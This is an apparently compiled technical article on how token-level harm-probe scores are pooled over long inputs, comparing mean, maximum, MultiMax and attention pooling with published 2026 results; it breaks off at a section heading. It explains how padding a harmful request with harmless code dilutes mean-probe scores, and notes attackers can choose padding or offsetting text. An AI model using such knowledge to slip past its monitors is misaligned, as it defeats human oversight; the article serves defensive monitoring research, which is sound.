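# Pooling token-level harm probe scores over long contexts

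## What is a harm probe, and why must its token scores be combined?

A harm probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and outputs a score for signs of misuse, such as a request for help breaking into a computer network. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that developers want such monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not yet reliably stop determined users. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds in its internal states, and their use as safety monitors is recent. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both describe probes built for their live services.

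A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, that represents the token in the context of the preceding text. A text of a thousand tokens therefore produces a thousand activations at each layer. Anyone building a probe must choose which layers it reads. Kramár and colleagues use the layer halfway up the stack. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) joins the activations from all layers into one long list, and its probe let more attacks through when it was given fewer layers.

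### Why use activations at all?

A second language model can read and judge the same text instead of a probe, but every token then has to pass through another network. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. A probe avoids nearly all of that cost because it uses activations the main model has already computed to answer the user. The only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

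Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the computation a linear probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A probe that uses all of these numbers needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377 thousand operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). Passing the same token through Gemma 3 4B, a small model that might serve as an external classifier, takes about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many. Other papers report different ratios because they compare probes with different classifiers. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes need over 10,000 times less computation than a language model given the same task, and McKenzie and colleagues claim a factor of about a million.

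It is less clear whether this saving reduces accuracy. Kramár and colleagues found their best probes comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at spotting requests for cyberattacks. In *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, Li and Xue (2026) compared their probe with dedicated guard models on human labels and concluded that the probe was the weaker classifier. Its advantage was speed, since it took under a millisecond per token, while a separate guard model took about 480 milliseconds per response. A common compromise is a cascade, in which a probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a model that uses more compute.

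### One token, one score

The simplest probe holds one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The per-token score z, also called a logit, can be any number. It is positive when the activation looks like those from harmful training texts and negative when it looks like those from harmless ones. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. For example, it maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −3 to 0.05.

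To act on a score, an operator needs a threshold, the value above which the system flags a text. The sigmoid always rises with z, so a threshold of 2 on the final score and a threshold of 0.88 on the final probability flag the same texts.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the probe fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. The two rates do not matter equally, because harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about a hundred false alarms for each harmful request. Keeping both rates low is also hard. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect "high-stakes" conversations in general, not only misuse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of these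 conversations, and the best language model they tried caught 55%.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. The weights are a judgement, and they affect the error rates considerably. With an earlier version of the metric, which gave misses a weight of 1, the type of probe they eventually selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of short ordinary prompts. With the weight at 5, it missed 8.6% and raised false alarms on 0.7%. The probe design was the same in both cases. The new weight changed the threshold and possibly also which of the 100 trained copies of the probe was chosen, since the same metric decides that.

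### Many scores, one label

The probe described so far scores a single token, but its training labels apply to whole texts. Cybersecurity experts labelled each of Google DeepMind's attack prompts as a whole, and each of Anthropic's labels covers an exchange, meaning a user's input together with the model's answer. This is partly because labelling every token takes more work, but also because most words in a harmful text are ordinary, so it is hard to say which tokens of "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" make it harmful.

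One shortcut is to give each token the label of the whole text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with a model's answers. A harmless opening sentence is then labeled harmful in training whenever the answer later becomes harmful. The shortcut helps only with training, because a probe in use still produces one score per token, and the operator needs a single decision.

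The rule that turns the per-token scores into a single score is called pooling. Take a text of six tokens, on which a probe gives the scores −2, −1, 5, 3, −2 and −3. Three simple rules give three different results:

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Pooled score | Flagged at a threshold of 2? | Flagged at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0 ÷ 6 | 0 | no | no |
| Best two-token rolling mean | (5 + 3) ÷ 2 | 4 | yes | no |
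| Maximum | highest single score | 5 | yes | yes |

The rolling mean here averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. At a threshold of 2, the mean lets through a text that both other rules flag. At 4.5, the rolling mean lets it through too, so only the remaining rule flags it. The probe and its weights are the same in every case.

The six scores alone are not enough to determine which verdict is right. The mean misses a harmful request if the 5 and the 3 fall on a real request for attack code, while the other two rules raise a false alarm if those scores fall on the name of a famous computer virus in a history essay.

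The result also depends on where the sigmoid is applied. Averaging the six scores and then applying the sigmoid gives 0.5. Applying the sigmoid to each token's score and then averaging gives 0.42, because no token can contribute more than 1, however high its score. Published probes differ on this order. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues propose an exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, and compute it on the scores after the sigmoid. Kramár and colleagues test what they describe as the same rule on the raw scores.

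### A common scheme

Most of these probes fit one scheme, which Kramár and colleagues lay out. The probe first transforms each activation. For a linear probe this step does nothing; for their own designs it is a small neural network with two layers of width 100. One or more heads, parallel scoring units with their own learned weights, then score every transformed activation. Each head pools its scores over all positions in the text, and the probe adds up the results. Writing yⱼ for the transformed activation of token j and vₕ for the weights of head h, the score of a text is

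f = Σₕ poolⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The mean linear probe has one head, applies no transformation and averages the token scores. MultiMax, one of the designs that Google DeepMind proposed for long inputs, uses several heads and takes a maximum instead. An attention probe takes a weighted average and computes the weights from the activations themselves, so some tokens count more than others.

McKenzie and colleagues give an example of how much such weights can affect the verdict. In one of their test prompts, the dangerous word "jammer" received a high score, but the attention weights were largest on "research" and "purposes", so the pooled verdict was low-stakes. Whether that verdict was right depends on what one thinks the user wanted.

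For the mean linear probe, averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same number as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore train on a single averaged activation per text, which takes very little compute. This shortcut fails if the transformation is a neural network or the pooling step is a maximum.

A probe can also be used with a different pooling rule from the one it was trained with. The moving-average probe of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, is a mean probe with a different final pooling step. Li and Xue kept a trained probe fixed and changed only the rule. The maximum did best on their data, the mean of the three highest scores came very close, and the 90th percentile did much worse on long sequences. McKenzie and colleagues trained a separate probe for each rule and found something like the reverse: attention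 weights and the plain mean were among the best, and the maximum did comparatively well on only one dataset, of medical dialogues. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its words, while the maximum uses only the highest token score. That seems plausible, and it means the best rule depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Neither ranking is strong evidence about very long texts, since Li and Xue trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens.

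### Finished texts and running answers

Pooling also depends on when the probe makes its decision. Kramár and colleagues monitor only user input, which is complete before the model begins to answer, and the probe makes one decision about the whole input. They did not study whether a probe could flag an answer part-way through.

Streaming detection scores an answer while the model is producing it, so that the system can stop the answer before the user reads the most harmful part. The monitor checks the score after every token, and an alarm cannot be reversed because it ends the answer. In effect, the score of the whole answer is the highest score that the monitor reached at any point. Li and Xue point out that a monitor that fires at the first token above the threshold is applying the maximum rule.

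The same thing happens to an average. In the six-token example, the running mean after each token is −2, −1.5, 0.67, 1.25, 0.6 and 0. At a threshold of 1, a monitor that checks only the finished text computes a mean of 0 and does not flag the text. A streaming monitor with the same rule and threshold stops the text at the fourth token. A threshold that suits finished texts will therefore raise more false alarms in streaming use, so operators have to set a separate threshold there.

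*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using the highest score that each safe answer in a calibration set reaches. The paper reports the share of harmful answers caught, how many the probe caught before the answer was complete, and how far into the answer the first alarm came. The last two measures do not apply to a finished input. Subtracting the reported counts leaves only 28 safe answers in the calibration set, which is too few to pin down a false-alarm rate of 1%, let alone the lower rates that a public service needs.

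### The gap in length

Google DeepMind's attack examples for training were all shorter than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. For their long test inputs, Kramár and colleagues surrounded short requests with code from public repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a maximum of 1,040,000. On these inputs, a pooling rule has to combine over ninety times as many scores as it did on the training attacks. Training directly on long inputs is possible but takes far more computing resources, so they didn't do it for most of their probes.

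They also left long inputs out of the validation data, the separate set of texts they use to choose the threshold. The probe's weights and the threshold therefore both come from short texts, and nothing in the procedure corrects pooled scores if they drift up or down as inputs get longer.

Most of the direct evidence on such lengths comes from this one paper, published in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut their texts off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs at Anthropic.

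## Why does averaging miss a short harmful passage in a long document?

A mean gives every token the same weight, so a passage counts only in proportion to its share of the text. Take a text of n tokens that contains a harmful passage of k tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token in the passage scores a and every other token scores b, where b is the lower number. The mean is then

mean = [k·a + (n − k)·b] / n = b + (k/n)(a − b)

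A text with no harmful passage has a mean score of b. A harmful passage raises the mean above b by the gap a − b multiplied by the passage's share of the text, k/n. Adding harmless text shrinks this share without changing the gap, so the mean falls towards b, an effect called dilution.

For a passage of 50 tokens with a = 6 and b = −2, the formula gives:

| Length of text (tokens) | Harmful share | Mean score |
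|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 200 | 25% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5% | −1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | −1.96 |
| 900,000 | 0.006% | −1.9996 |

At a threshold of 0, the probe flags only the 100-token text, although all five texts contain the same passage with the same token scores.

The formula can also be turned round to find how large a share the passage needs. The mean exceeds a threshold t only if

k/n > (t − b) / (a − b)

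With these scores and a threshold of 0, the harmful passage has to fill more than a quarter of the text to be flagged, which is more than 225,000 tokens in an input of 900,000. Alternatively, the 50 harmful tokens would have to score about 36,000 each instead of 6. Applying the sigmoid before averaging doesn't help, because the same formula holds with 0.998 in place of 6 and 0.12 in place of −2.

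### Could a lower threshold fix it?

In this simplified example, a threshold of −1.9998 would catch the passage even at 900,000 tokens, because every harmless text scores exactly −2. Real harmless documents have different average scores. If one codebase averages −2.0 and another −1.9, the difference is 225 times the 0.00044 that the passage adds. A threshold low enough to catch the attack in the first codebase would then flag the second even with no attack in it.

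The signal fades even if all harmless text has the same average. Suppose the token scores vary at random around their average, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean of n scores then has a standard deviation of 2/√n, while the passage raises it by 400/n. Dividing the second by the first gives the size of the signal relative to the noise:

(400/n) / (2/√n) = 200/√n

Averaging smooths out random variation as a text grows, but it shrinks the contribution of a passage of fixed length faster. At 1,000 tokens the signal is about six times the noise, at 40,000 the two are equal, and at 900,000 the signal is about a fifth of the noise. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, which makes the mean noisier than this calculation assumes.

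### The test on near-maximal prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set contained 3,175 short texts. To get code for the long prompts, they had Gemini recall repositories related to each request and kept those with permissive licences. They placed the harmful request before all the code, after all of it, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts came from ordinary coding questions, with the code before or after the question.

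For each type of probe, they kept the best of 100 copies trained from different random starting points, judged by weighted error on the short validation texts. The mean-pooled linear probe did as follows under their final metric, which gives misses a weight of 5, and under the earlier one, which gives them a weight of 1:

| Test set | Type of error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
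| Short attacks | missed | 13.69% | 29.93% |
| Long attacks | missed | 99.13% | 100% |
| Short ordinary prompts | false alarms | 1.05% | 0.06% |
| Long ordinary prompts | false alarms | 0.5% | 0% |

With the main weighting, the probe caught about 86% of attacks in short prompts but only 0.87% of those in long prompts. Its false-alarm rate on long prompts was low, at 0.5%, because it flagged hardly any long prompts at all. At that threshold, its output was almost useless for telling whether a long prompt contained an attack.

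Raising the weight on misses from 1 to 5 lowered the threshold. This more than halved the misses on short attacks, but it raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.06% to 1.05%. It made almost no difference on long attacks. Both thresholds come from short texts, so these figures don't show how well a separate threshold for long inputs would work, though the arithmetic above suggests it would work badly.

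An unlucky choice among the 100 copies of the mean probe doesn't explain the result. The chosen copy had a weighted test error of 0.062 across all test sets, compared with a median of 0.064 and a minimum of 0.061 among the 100 copies.

### How many attacks does the figure cover?

The paper is inconsistent about how many long attacks it used for testing. Its table of sample sizes lists 1,718, but its description of the filtering says that 1,711 of 2,147 long prompts were removed because their requests also appeared in the short training data, which leaves 436. Neither total fits the published results. Except for the rate of a probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long inputs, every miss rate on long attacks in the main results matches a whole number of prompts out of 231. For example, 99.13% is 229 out of 231. The short attacks have a similar problem. The table lists 918 of them, but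 13.69% matches 59 out of 431 and no whole number out of 918.

The confusion matters when comparing probes whose miss rates are a few points apart, but much less for the mean probe. If that probe caught 2 of 231 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 97% to nearly 100%. Leaked training data could not have produced so many misses either, because an attack should be easier for a probe to detect if the probe was trained on the same request.

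### Why a request at the start is the most telling case

A probe could miss a harmful request in a long document for two reasons. The request's activations might change when it is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code, so that its tokens no longer score high. Or its tokens might still score high, but the pooling rule might produce a low overall score. The request's position in the document helps distinguish these explanations.

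In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A request at the start of a prompt therefore has the same activations, and gets the same probe scores, whether a million tokens of code follow it or none. If the probe flags the request on its own but misses it when code follows, the reason is that the average now includes the code's scores as well.

A request at the end is harder to interpret because the model computes the request's activations after processing all of the code, so both explanations remain possible.

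However, the code tokens that follow a request can pick up information from it, which might raise their scores. In the formula, b would then be slightly higher after a harmful request than after a harmless one. This would help a mean probe, because averaging doesn't dilute a small rise that is spread over 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues give one miss rate for all three positions together, so for most probes we can't tell the two explanations apart. But the mean probe's miss rate is so high that a breakdown could make little difference. If a third of the 231 prompts, or 77, had the request at the start, the probe missed at least 75 of them, because it caught only two attacks in total. The paper doesn't give the real proportions, but any roughly even split would show that pooling alone is enough to make the mean probe fail.

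The same paper also tested an exponential moving average probe, which differs from the mean probe only in its final pooling step. It missed 1.73% of the long attacks, though with many more false alarms, so the long prompts evidently still contained high scores that a different pooling rule could detect.

### Limits of the test

The mean probe in this comparison may be weaker than it needed to be. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public classification datasets with another Google model, Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a linear classifier from earlier work on the same data. They attributed the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes.

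The mean probe also did badly on tests without very long inputs. It missed 70% of attacks that used known jailbreaks (rewordings or additions designed to get past a model's safeguards) and 63% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Some of the multi-turn misses may be due to dilution on a smaller scale, since those conversations begin harmlessly. A better-trained linear probe would probably have missed fewer attacks in general, but dividing by n would still have diluted the scores of harmful passages in long inputs.

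A larger gap in the evidence is the absence of any lengths between the short attacks and the near-maximal prompts. The formula puts the point of failure at

n = k(a − b) / (t − b)

but the paper doesn't publish typical values of a, b or k, so nobody can use it to work out whether the mean probe fails at 5,000 tokens or at 200,000. An operator whose users mostly paste in reports of 30,000 tokens learns little from a test at 900,000. Someone trying to evade the monitor, on the other hand, can choose how much code to add. For deliberate misuse, a nearly full prompt is a reasonable worst case.

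The padding is also artificial and consists entirely of code. Real long inputs include contracts, books, chat histories and AI agent logs, and probe scores on their harmless text may vary more or less than scores on harmless code. Because the pipeline looked for repositories related to each request, the code around an attack may have looked more like security code than the code around an ordinary question did. That would make the attacks easier for a mean probe to catch, so it can't explain the misses, but it could distort comparisons between other pooling rules.

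The long attacks also used different requests from the short ones, so the rise from 13.69% to 99.13% doesn't compare the same requests at two lengths, although a difference in the requests could hardly account for a gap that wide. The paper describes no check that Gemini would have carried out a request buried in a million tokens, so some of the long attacks that the probe missed may have been harmless in practice. Kramár and colleagues did make such a check for a separate set of rewritten attacks, using an automatic judge to compare the answers with those of a Gemini model without safety training.

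### Separating dilution from length

No other evaluation from 2026 appears to test a mean-pooled harm probe on inputs ranging from short to very long. The closest evidence comes from detectors that take the text itself as input.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They hid unsafe passages in Wikipedia text at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words and at five positions from beginning to end. As a control, they repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole length. This control has no harmless filler, so any drop in detection there has to come from length itself.

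With harmless filler, the guardrails caught 76% of unsafe texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. With the repeated passage, they caught 85% and 68%, so length alone reduced detection somewhat, but dilution reduced it considerably more.

A further experiment on six of the guardrails supports this. Given full texts, these models caught 47.8% of unsafe cases. When Chen and colleagues gave them only the unsafe passage, the figure rose to 70.2%. With an equal amount of randomly chosen filler instead, it fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text helped only when the harmful part stayed in.

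Guardrails of this kind don't average token scores. They classify the text at the final token, which draws on earlier tokens through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes. As the filler grew, the proportion of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. These figures therefore don't carry over to probes, but the control would. For a mean probe, a text made entirely of copies of a harmful passage has k = n, and the formula predicts a score of a at every length. If the score fell anyway, the activations would have to be changing with length. The experiment would take little effort, and it would settle whether they do, which the Google DeepMind results leave partly open.

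*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The detector scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score. The test uses 500 harmless and 500 injected documents at each of seven lengths from 20 to 2,000 words, and measures both how well the scores rank documents and how a fixed threshold performs. The ranking stayed almost perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.9978 at every length. At 2,000 words, however, the fixed threshold flagged every harmless document, even though the scores still separated harmless documents from injected ones. For a mean probe, dilution predicts that the ranking itself gets worse with length, but checking this would take both kinds of measurement at each length.

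### When averaging works well

The mean can still work well when the evidence of harm runs through the whole text. The harmful share k/n in the formula then stays constant as the text grows, because it shrinks only if the harmful part stays the same size. The gap between harmful and harmless texts therefore stays constant too, while averaging over more tokens reduces the noise.

Detecting high-stakes conversations seems to be a task of this kind, which would explain why the mean was among the best rules McKenzie and colleagues tested. They compared it with the maximum, the last token, the highest rolling mean over 40 tokens, attention weights, and a "softmax" average that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on other sources, including medical notes and real conversations with chatbots. The attention probe did best on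 their development data, but its lead over the softmax and mean probes was small. With little training data, the mean probe was the strongest of the three, which is consistent with its having no weighting to learn. This matters to a developer who has only a few hundred labelled attacks.

These texts were short, averaging about 300 tokens according to He, Sel and colleagues (2026) in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They compared probes on the same data and on exchanges about biological and chemical weapons that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Their method, which averages only the highest-scoring windows of a text, beat the mean probe and every other probe they tried on the weapons exchanges, but came slightly behind the best of the older rules on the short high-stakes texts. We would expect this pattern from dilution, but He and colleagues point out that the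 two datasets also differ in how carefully their creators defined what counts as harmful, so length may not be the main cause.

More recent work also finds that the mean transfers well to new kinds of data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained high-stakes probes for Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic single messages and tested them on 2,984 real multi-turn conversations. A mean-pooled linear probe scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.755 for an attention probe and about 0.69 for two probes that used only the last token. The lead over attention is small and comes from a single model, so it is good evidence that the mean is competitive but only weak evidence that it is better. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports something similar for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Averaging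 over an answer's tokens worked about as well as using only the last token on familiar data, but held up better on unfamiliar data.

Dilution affected the results even on these short texts. When Bajwa and Poesio prepared their high-stakes data, they found that 53% of the tokens in a training example were formatting markers, identical in harmful and harmless examples. They removed the markers because these were diluting the average. By the formula, uninformative tokens that make up 53% of a text cut the gap between the two classes by about half.

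In the same study, the mean probes came last on a task about sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In one example, a user claims that the city of Bishkek is in Germany, and the model replies either "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" or the same sentence ending in "Kyrgyzstan". Each reply is only 12 to 14 tokens long. On a held-out set of similar replies about arithmetic, the best probe used the last token alone and reached an AUROC of 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the mean probes' poor performance to dilution by the words that both replies share.

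## Why does taking the highest token score raise more false alarms as inputs grow?

Taking the maximum avoids dilution because harmless tokens can't lower it. If a request at the start of a prompt contains a token that scores 6, the highest score in the prompt is at least 6, whether 100 or 900,000 tokens of code follow. But a single harmless token with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and every added token is another chance for that to happen.

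Suppose that each harmless token crosses the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. One token stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, and all n tokens stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a false alarm on the whole text is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a p of one in a million, this gives:

| Length of harmless text (tokens) | Chance of a false alarm |
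|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | 59% |

To keep false alarms at 1% for texts of 900,000 tokens, a harmless token could cross the threshold only about once in 90 million. Short validation texts can hardly reveal errors that rare. Kramár and colleagues list 8,283 ordinary short prompts for validation. If these averaged 500 tokens, they would contain about four million tokens, fewer than five prompts of 900,000 tokens. A probe whose harmless tokens cross the threshold once in four million could easily show no errors on this sample and still flag a fifth of the harmless long prompts.

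### How far the highest score rises

If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of n independent scores is on average roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. This formula gives 3.3 standard deviations for 200 tokens and 5.2 for 900,000. The true averages are a little lower, about 2.7 and 4.8, but the rise is about two standard deviations either way.

If harmless scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the example on averaging, the highest score is typically about 3.5 in a text of 200 tokens and 7.7 in one of 900,000. A threshold of 6 would flag 0.6% of the short texts and practically all of the long ones. The maximum rises slowly with length, but even a slow rise can greatly increase false alarms when the threshold is fixed. If very high scores are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the maximum rises faster.

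### Why real tokens are not independent

Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same preceding text, so their activations and scores tend to be similar. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), which studies detectors of machine-written text, derives this similarity for a simplified one-layer language model. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also concludes that adjacent scores are not independent. Neither paper covers harm probes, but the same reasoning should apply to them.

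When neighbouring tokens get similar scores, a text has fewer independent chances of a false alarm. In the extreme case where each block of 100 tokens shares one score, a text of 900,000 tokens has only 9,000 chances. A per-token false-alarm probability p of one in a million then gives false alarms on 0.9% of texts, rather than the 59% expected if every token's score were independent.

Scores also depend on the subject of the document. Code for a network scanner probably contains many more high-scoring tokens than code for a recipe website. This clustering makes the average false-alarm rate lower than the formula gives, because several stray tokens in one document still raise only one alarm. It also makes the false alarms fall repeatedly on the same users, such as security engineers.

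### MultiMax and the number of heads

MultiMax applies the maximum separately to each head and adds the results:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Head h gives token j the score vₕ · yⱼ, and each head can take its maximum from a different token. One head might score highest on the name of an exploit and another on a phrase asking for instructions. These tokens are close together in a short attack, but in a long harmless prompt they can be half a million tokens apart and unrelated. MultiMax adds their scores in the same way in both cases.

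More heads can make the problem worse, because every head's maximum rises with length. If each maximum rises by two standard deviations between 200 and 900,000 tokens, their sum rises by 20 of those standard deviations with ten heads and by 40 with twenty. If the heads vary independently, the spread of the sum grows only with the square root of their number, so doubling the heads widens it by about 41%. A threshold set just above the scores of short harmless texts therefore moves less than twice as far from their average score, while the rise with length doubles.

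Extra heads would do less damage if they all responded strongly to harmful requests, because the gap between harmful and harmless texts would also double. But a head that responds only weakly to harmful text still adds its highest stray score on every long prompt.

### What happened on near-maximal prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested three versions of MultiMax on their long prompts, with thresholds chosen on short texts:

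| Version | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, short ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with attention weights, pooled by maximum | 0% | 43.97% | 1.88% |
| Trained and pooled by maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Trained and pooled by maximum, 20 heads | 0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |

The mean probe missed 99.13% of the same attacks, so taking the maximum fixes dilution. But the 20-head version flags 82.14% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless for long inputs. The other versions seem to use ten heads by default. The gap between 7.76% and 82.14% fits the argument about extra heads, although each figure comes from one trained copy.

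The false-alarm rates are better supported than the miss rates. All three match whole numbers (357, 63 and 667) out of the 812 long harmless test prompts the paper lists, whereas the miss rates appear to be based on only 231 attacks. Catching all 231 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6%.

The 20-head probe may also have flagged some of the attacks only because of a stray token in the surrounding code. If that code triggers the probe as often as the code around ordinary questions does, the probe would have flagged about 190 of the 231 attacks even without a harmful request. It flagged all 231, so it does seem to respond to the requests themselves.

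The figures also give a rough idea of how far tokens are from independent. The rise from 1.88% to 43.97% fits the formula if long prompts had about 31 times as many independent chances of error as short ones. For the other two versions, the factors are about 27 and 153. The paper doesn't give the average length of the short ordinary prompts, but if it was 500 tokens, the long prompts had about 1,800 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens would then have added no new independent chance of error.

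### Training with one rule and deciding with another

The version with 43.97% false alarms was trained as an attention probe, so its score during training was a weighted average of the token scores. For the final decision, Kramár and colleagues dropped the weights and took the highest token score.

An attention probe can give a harmless token a high score with almost no effect on the training loss, as long as the token's weight is small. A token with a score of 20 and a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.02 to the weighted average, so training does little to lower its score. When the maximum replaces the average, the same token counts at its full score of 20.

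Training with the maximum removes this mismatch, because the highest score in each harmless text then counts directly towards the training error. This probably explains much of the drop from 43.97% to 7.76%. However, the maximum passes a training signal to only one token per head, and the training data still includes no long texts.

Using different pooling rules in training and testing need not be harmful, however. Kramár and colleagues trained another attention probe on averages over windows of ten tokens, then also pooled it by MultiMax. It missed 1.73% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.85% of the long ordinary prompts, far fewer than either ten-head version in the table. A likely reason is that a window of ten averages a stray high score with only nine others, so training on windows still penalises that score and keeps most single scores low. If so, training needs to penalise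 isolated high scores, and using the same pooling rule in training and testing is only one way to do that.

Mean probes have a similar weakness, because training on an average does little to control single-token scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their moving-average probe as a mean probe, and it needed strong regularization (a penalty on large weights) because single-token scores vary much more than averages do. The best setting was 100 times stronger than the one they used for probes that read only the last token.

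In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two streaming detectors, their own and the earlier Kelp, on answers from three language models and two datasets. Kelp raised more false alarms when it could stop an answer at any token than when it judged the completed answer, in all six combinations of model and dataset. In one combination, the rate rose from 2.6% to 7.5%. TRACE's rate rose in only one of the six, from 3.2% to 3.6%.

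TRACE computes a risk q for each token and combines these risks into 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ), which has the same form as the false-alarm formula. This total can never fall, so an answer crosses the threshold at some point if and only if its final total is above it. Training compares that final total with the answer's label, so TRACE is trained with the same rule it later uses to flag answers. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so this may not be the whole explanation. Length also remained a problem for both, and on one dataset most of their false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe answers.

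### Copies that look alike on short texts

Probes pooled by maximum also vary a lot between training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of MultiMax with the maximum. The median copy had a weighted test error of 0.076, the selected copy 0.054 and the best copy 0.029. For the mean probe, the median and best copies had almost the same error.

Rare high scores would produce this pattern. Two copies can make the same errors on short texts but differ in how often they give a harmless token an extreme score, and only long texts contain enough tokens to show the difference. The selection used short texts, so it could not reliably pick the copies that do well on long ones. The 7.76% and 82.14% are results for particular copies, and another set of 100 copies could give quite different numbers.

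### What an automated search found

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, the system generated and tested about 2,500 designs, two of which went into the main comparison.

The first, from early in the search, was MultiMax with one change: the probe learned how much weight to give each head instead of simply adding them up. It missed 7.79% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.11% of the long ordinary prompts. The second, from the end of the search, missed 4.76% and raised false alarms on 1.72%. According to the appendix on AlphaEvolve, this later design works as follows:

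1. A small neural network transforms each activation, and each head computes a score from the result.
2. Each head also computes a gate, a positive number that multiplies the score. A gate near zero removes the token's score almost entirely.
3. The probe takes both the maximum and the negated minimum of the gated scores for each head.
4. A final set of learned weights combines all of these values into one score.

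Training adds two penalties, one on large weights and one on heads whose weights point in similar directions.

Kramár and colleagues don't test which of these parts matters. The gates could plausibly reduce false alarms, since a stray token then needs both a high score and an open gate to cause one. The negated minimum might also help. Like the maximum, it grows with length, because a longer text has more chances of an extremely low score. If the final weights subtract it, its growth could cancel some of the growth in the maximum, but an attacker could then add text with very low scores to offset a harmful request. The paper doesn't report the learned weights, so it is unclear whether the probe subtracts the negated minimum.

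The results on long prompts are less independent for the probes AlphaEvolve found than for the other probes, because its search could favour designs that happened to work on long inputs. AlphaEvolve trained each candidate only on short texts, but according to the appendix, the score it used to compare designs included misses and false alarms on long data. According to the main text, however, the score left out false alarms on long prompts.

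Kramár and colleagues argue that this didn't contaminate the results much. They retrained both designs on the final training data, and both also did well on public datasets with a different model. The public dataset results provide little evidence about long inputs, because ordinary attention probes did equally well on those datasets but missed most of the long attacks. The AlphaEvolve figures show that a probe trained on short texts can work on long ones if researchers use long texts to choose its design. They are weaker evidence that researchers could find such a design without long texts.

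### Could the threshold rise with length?

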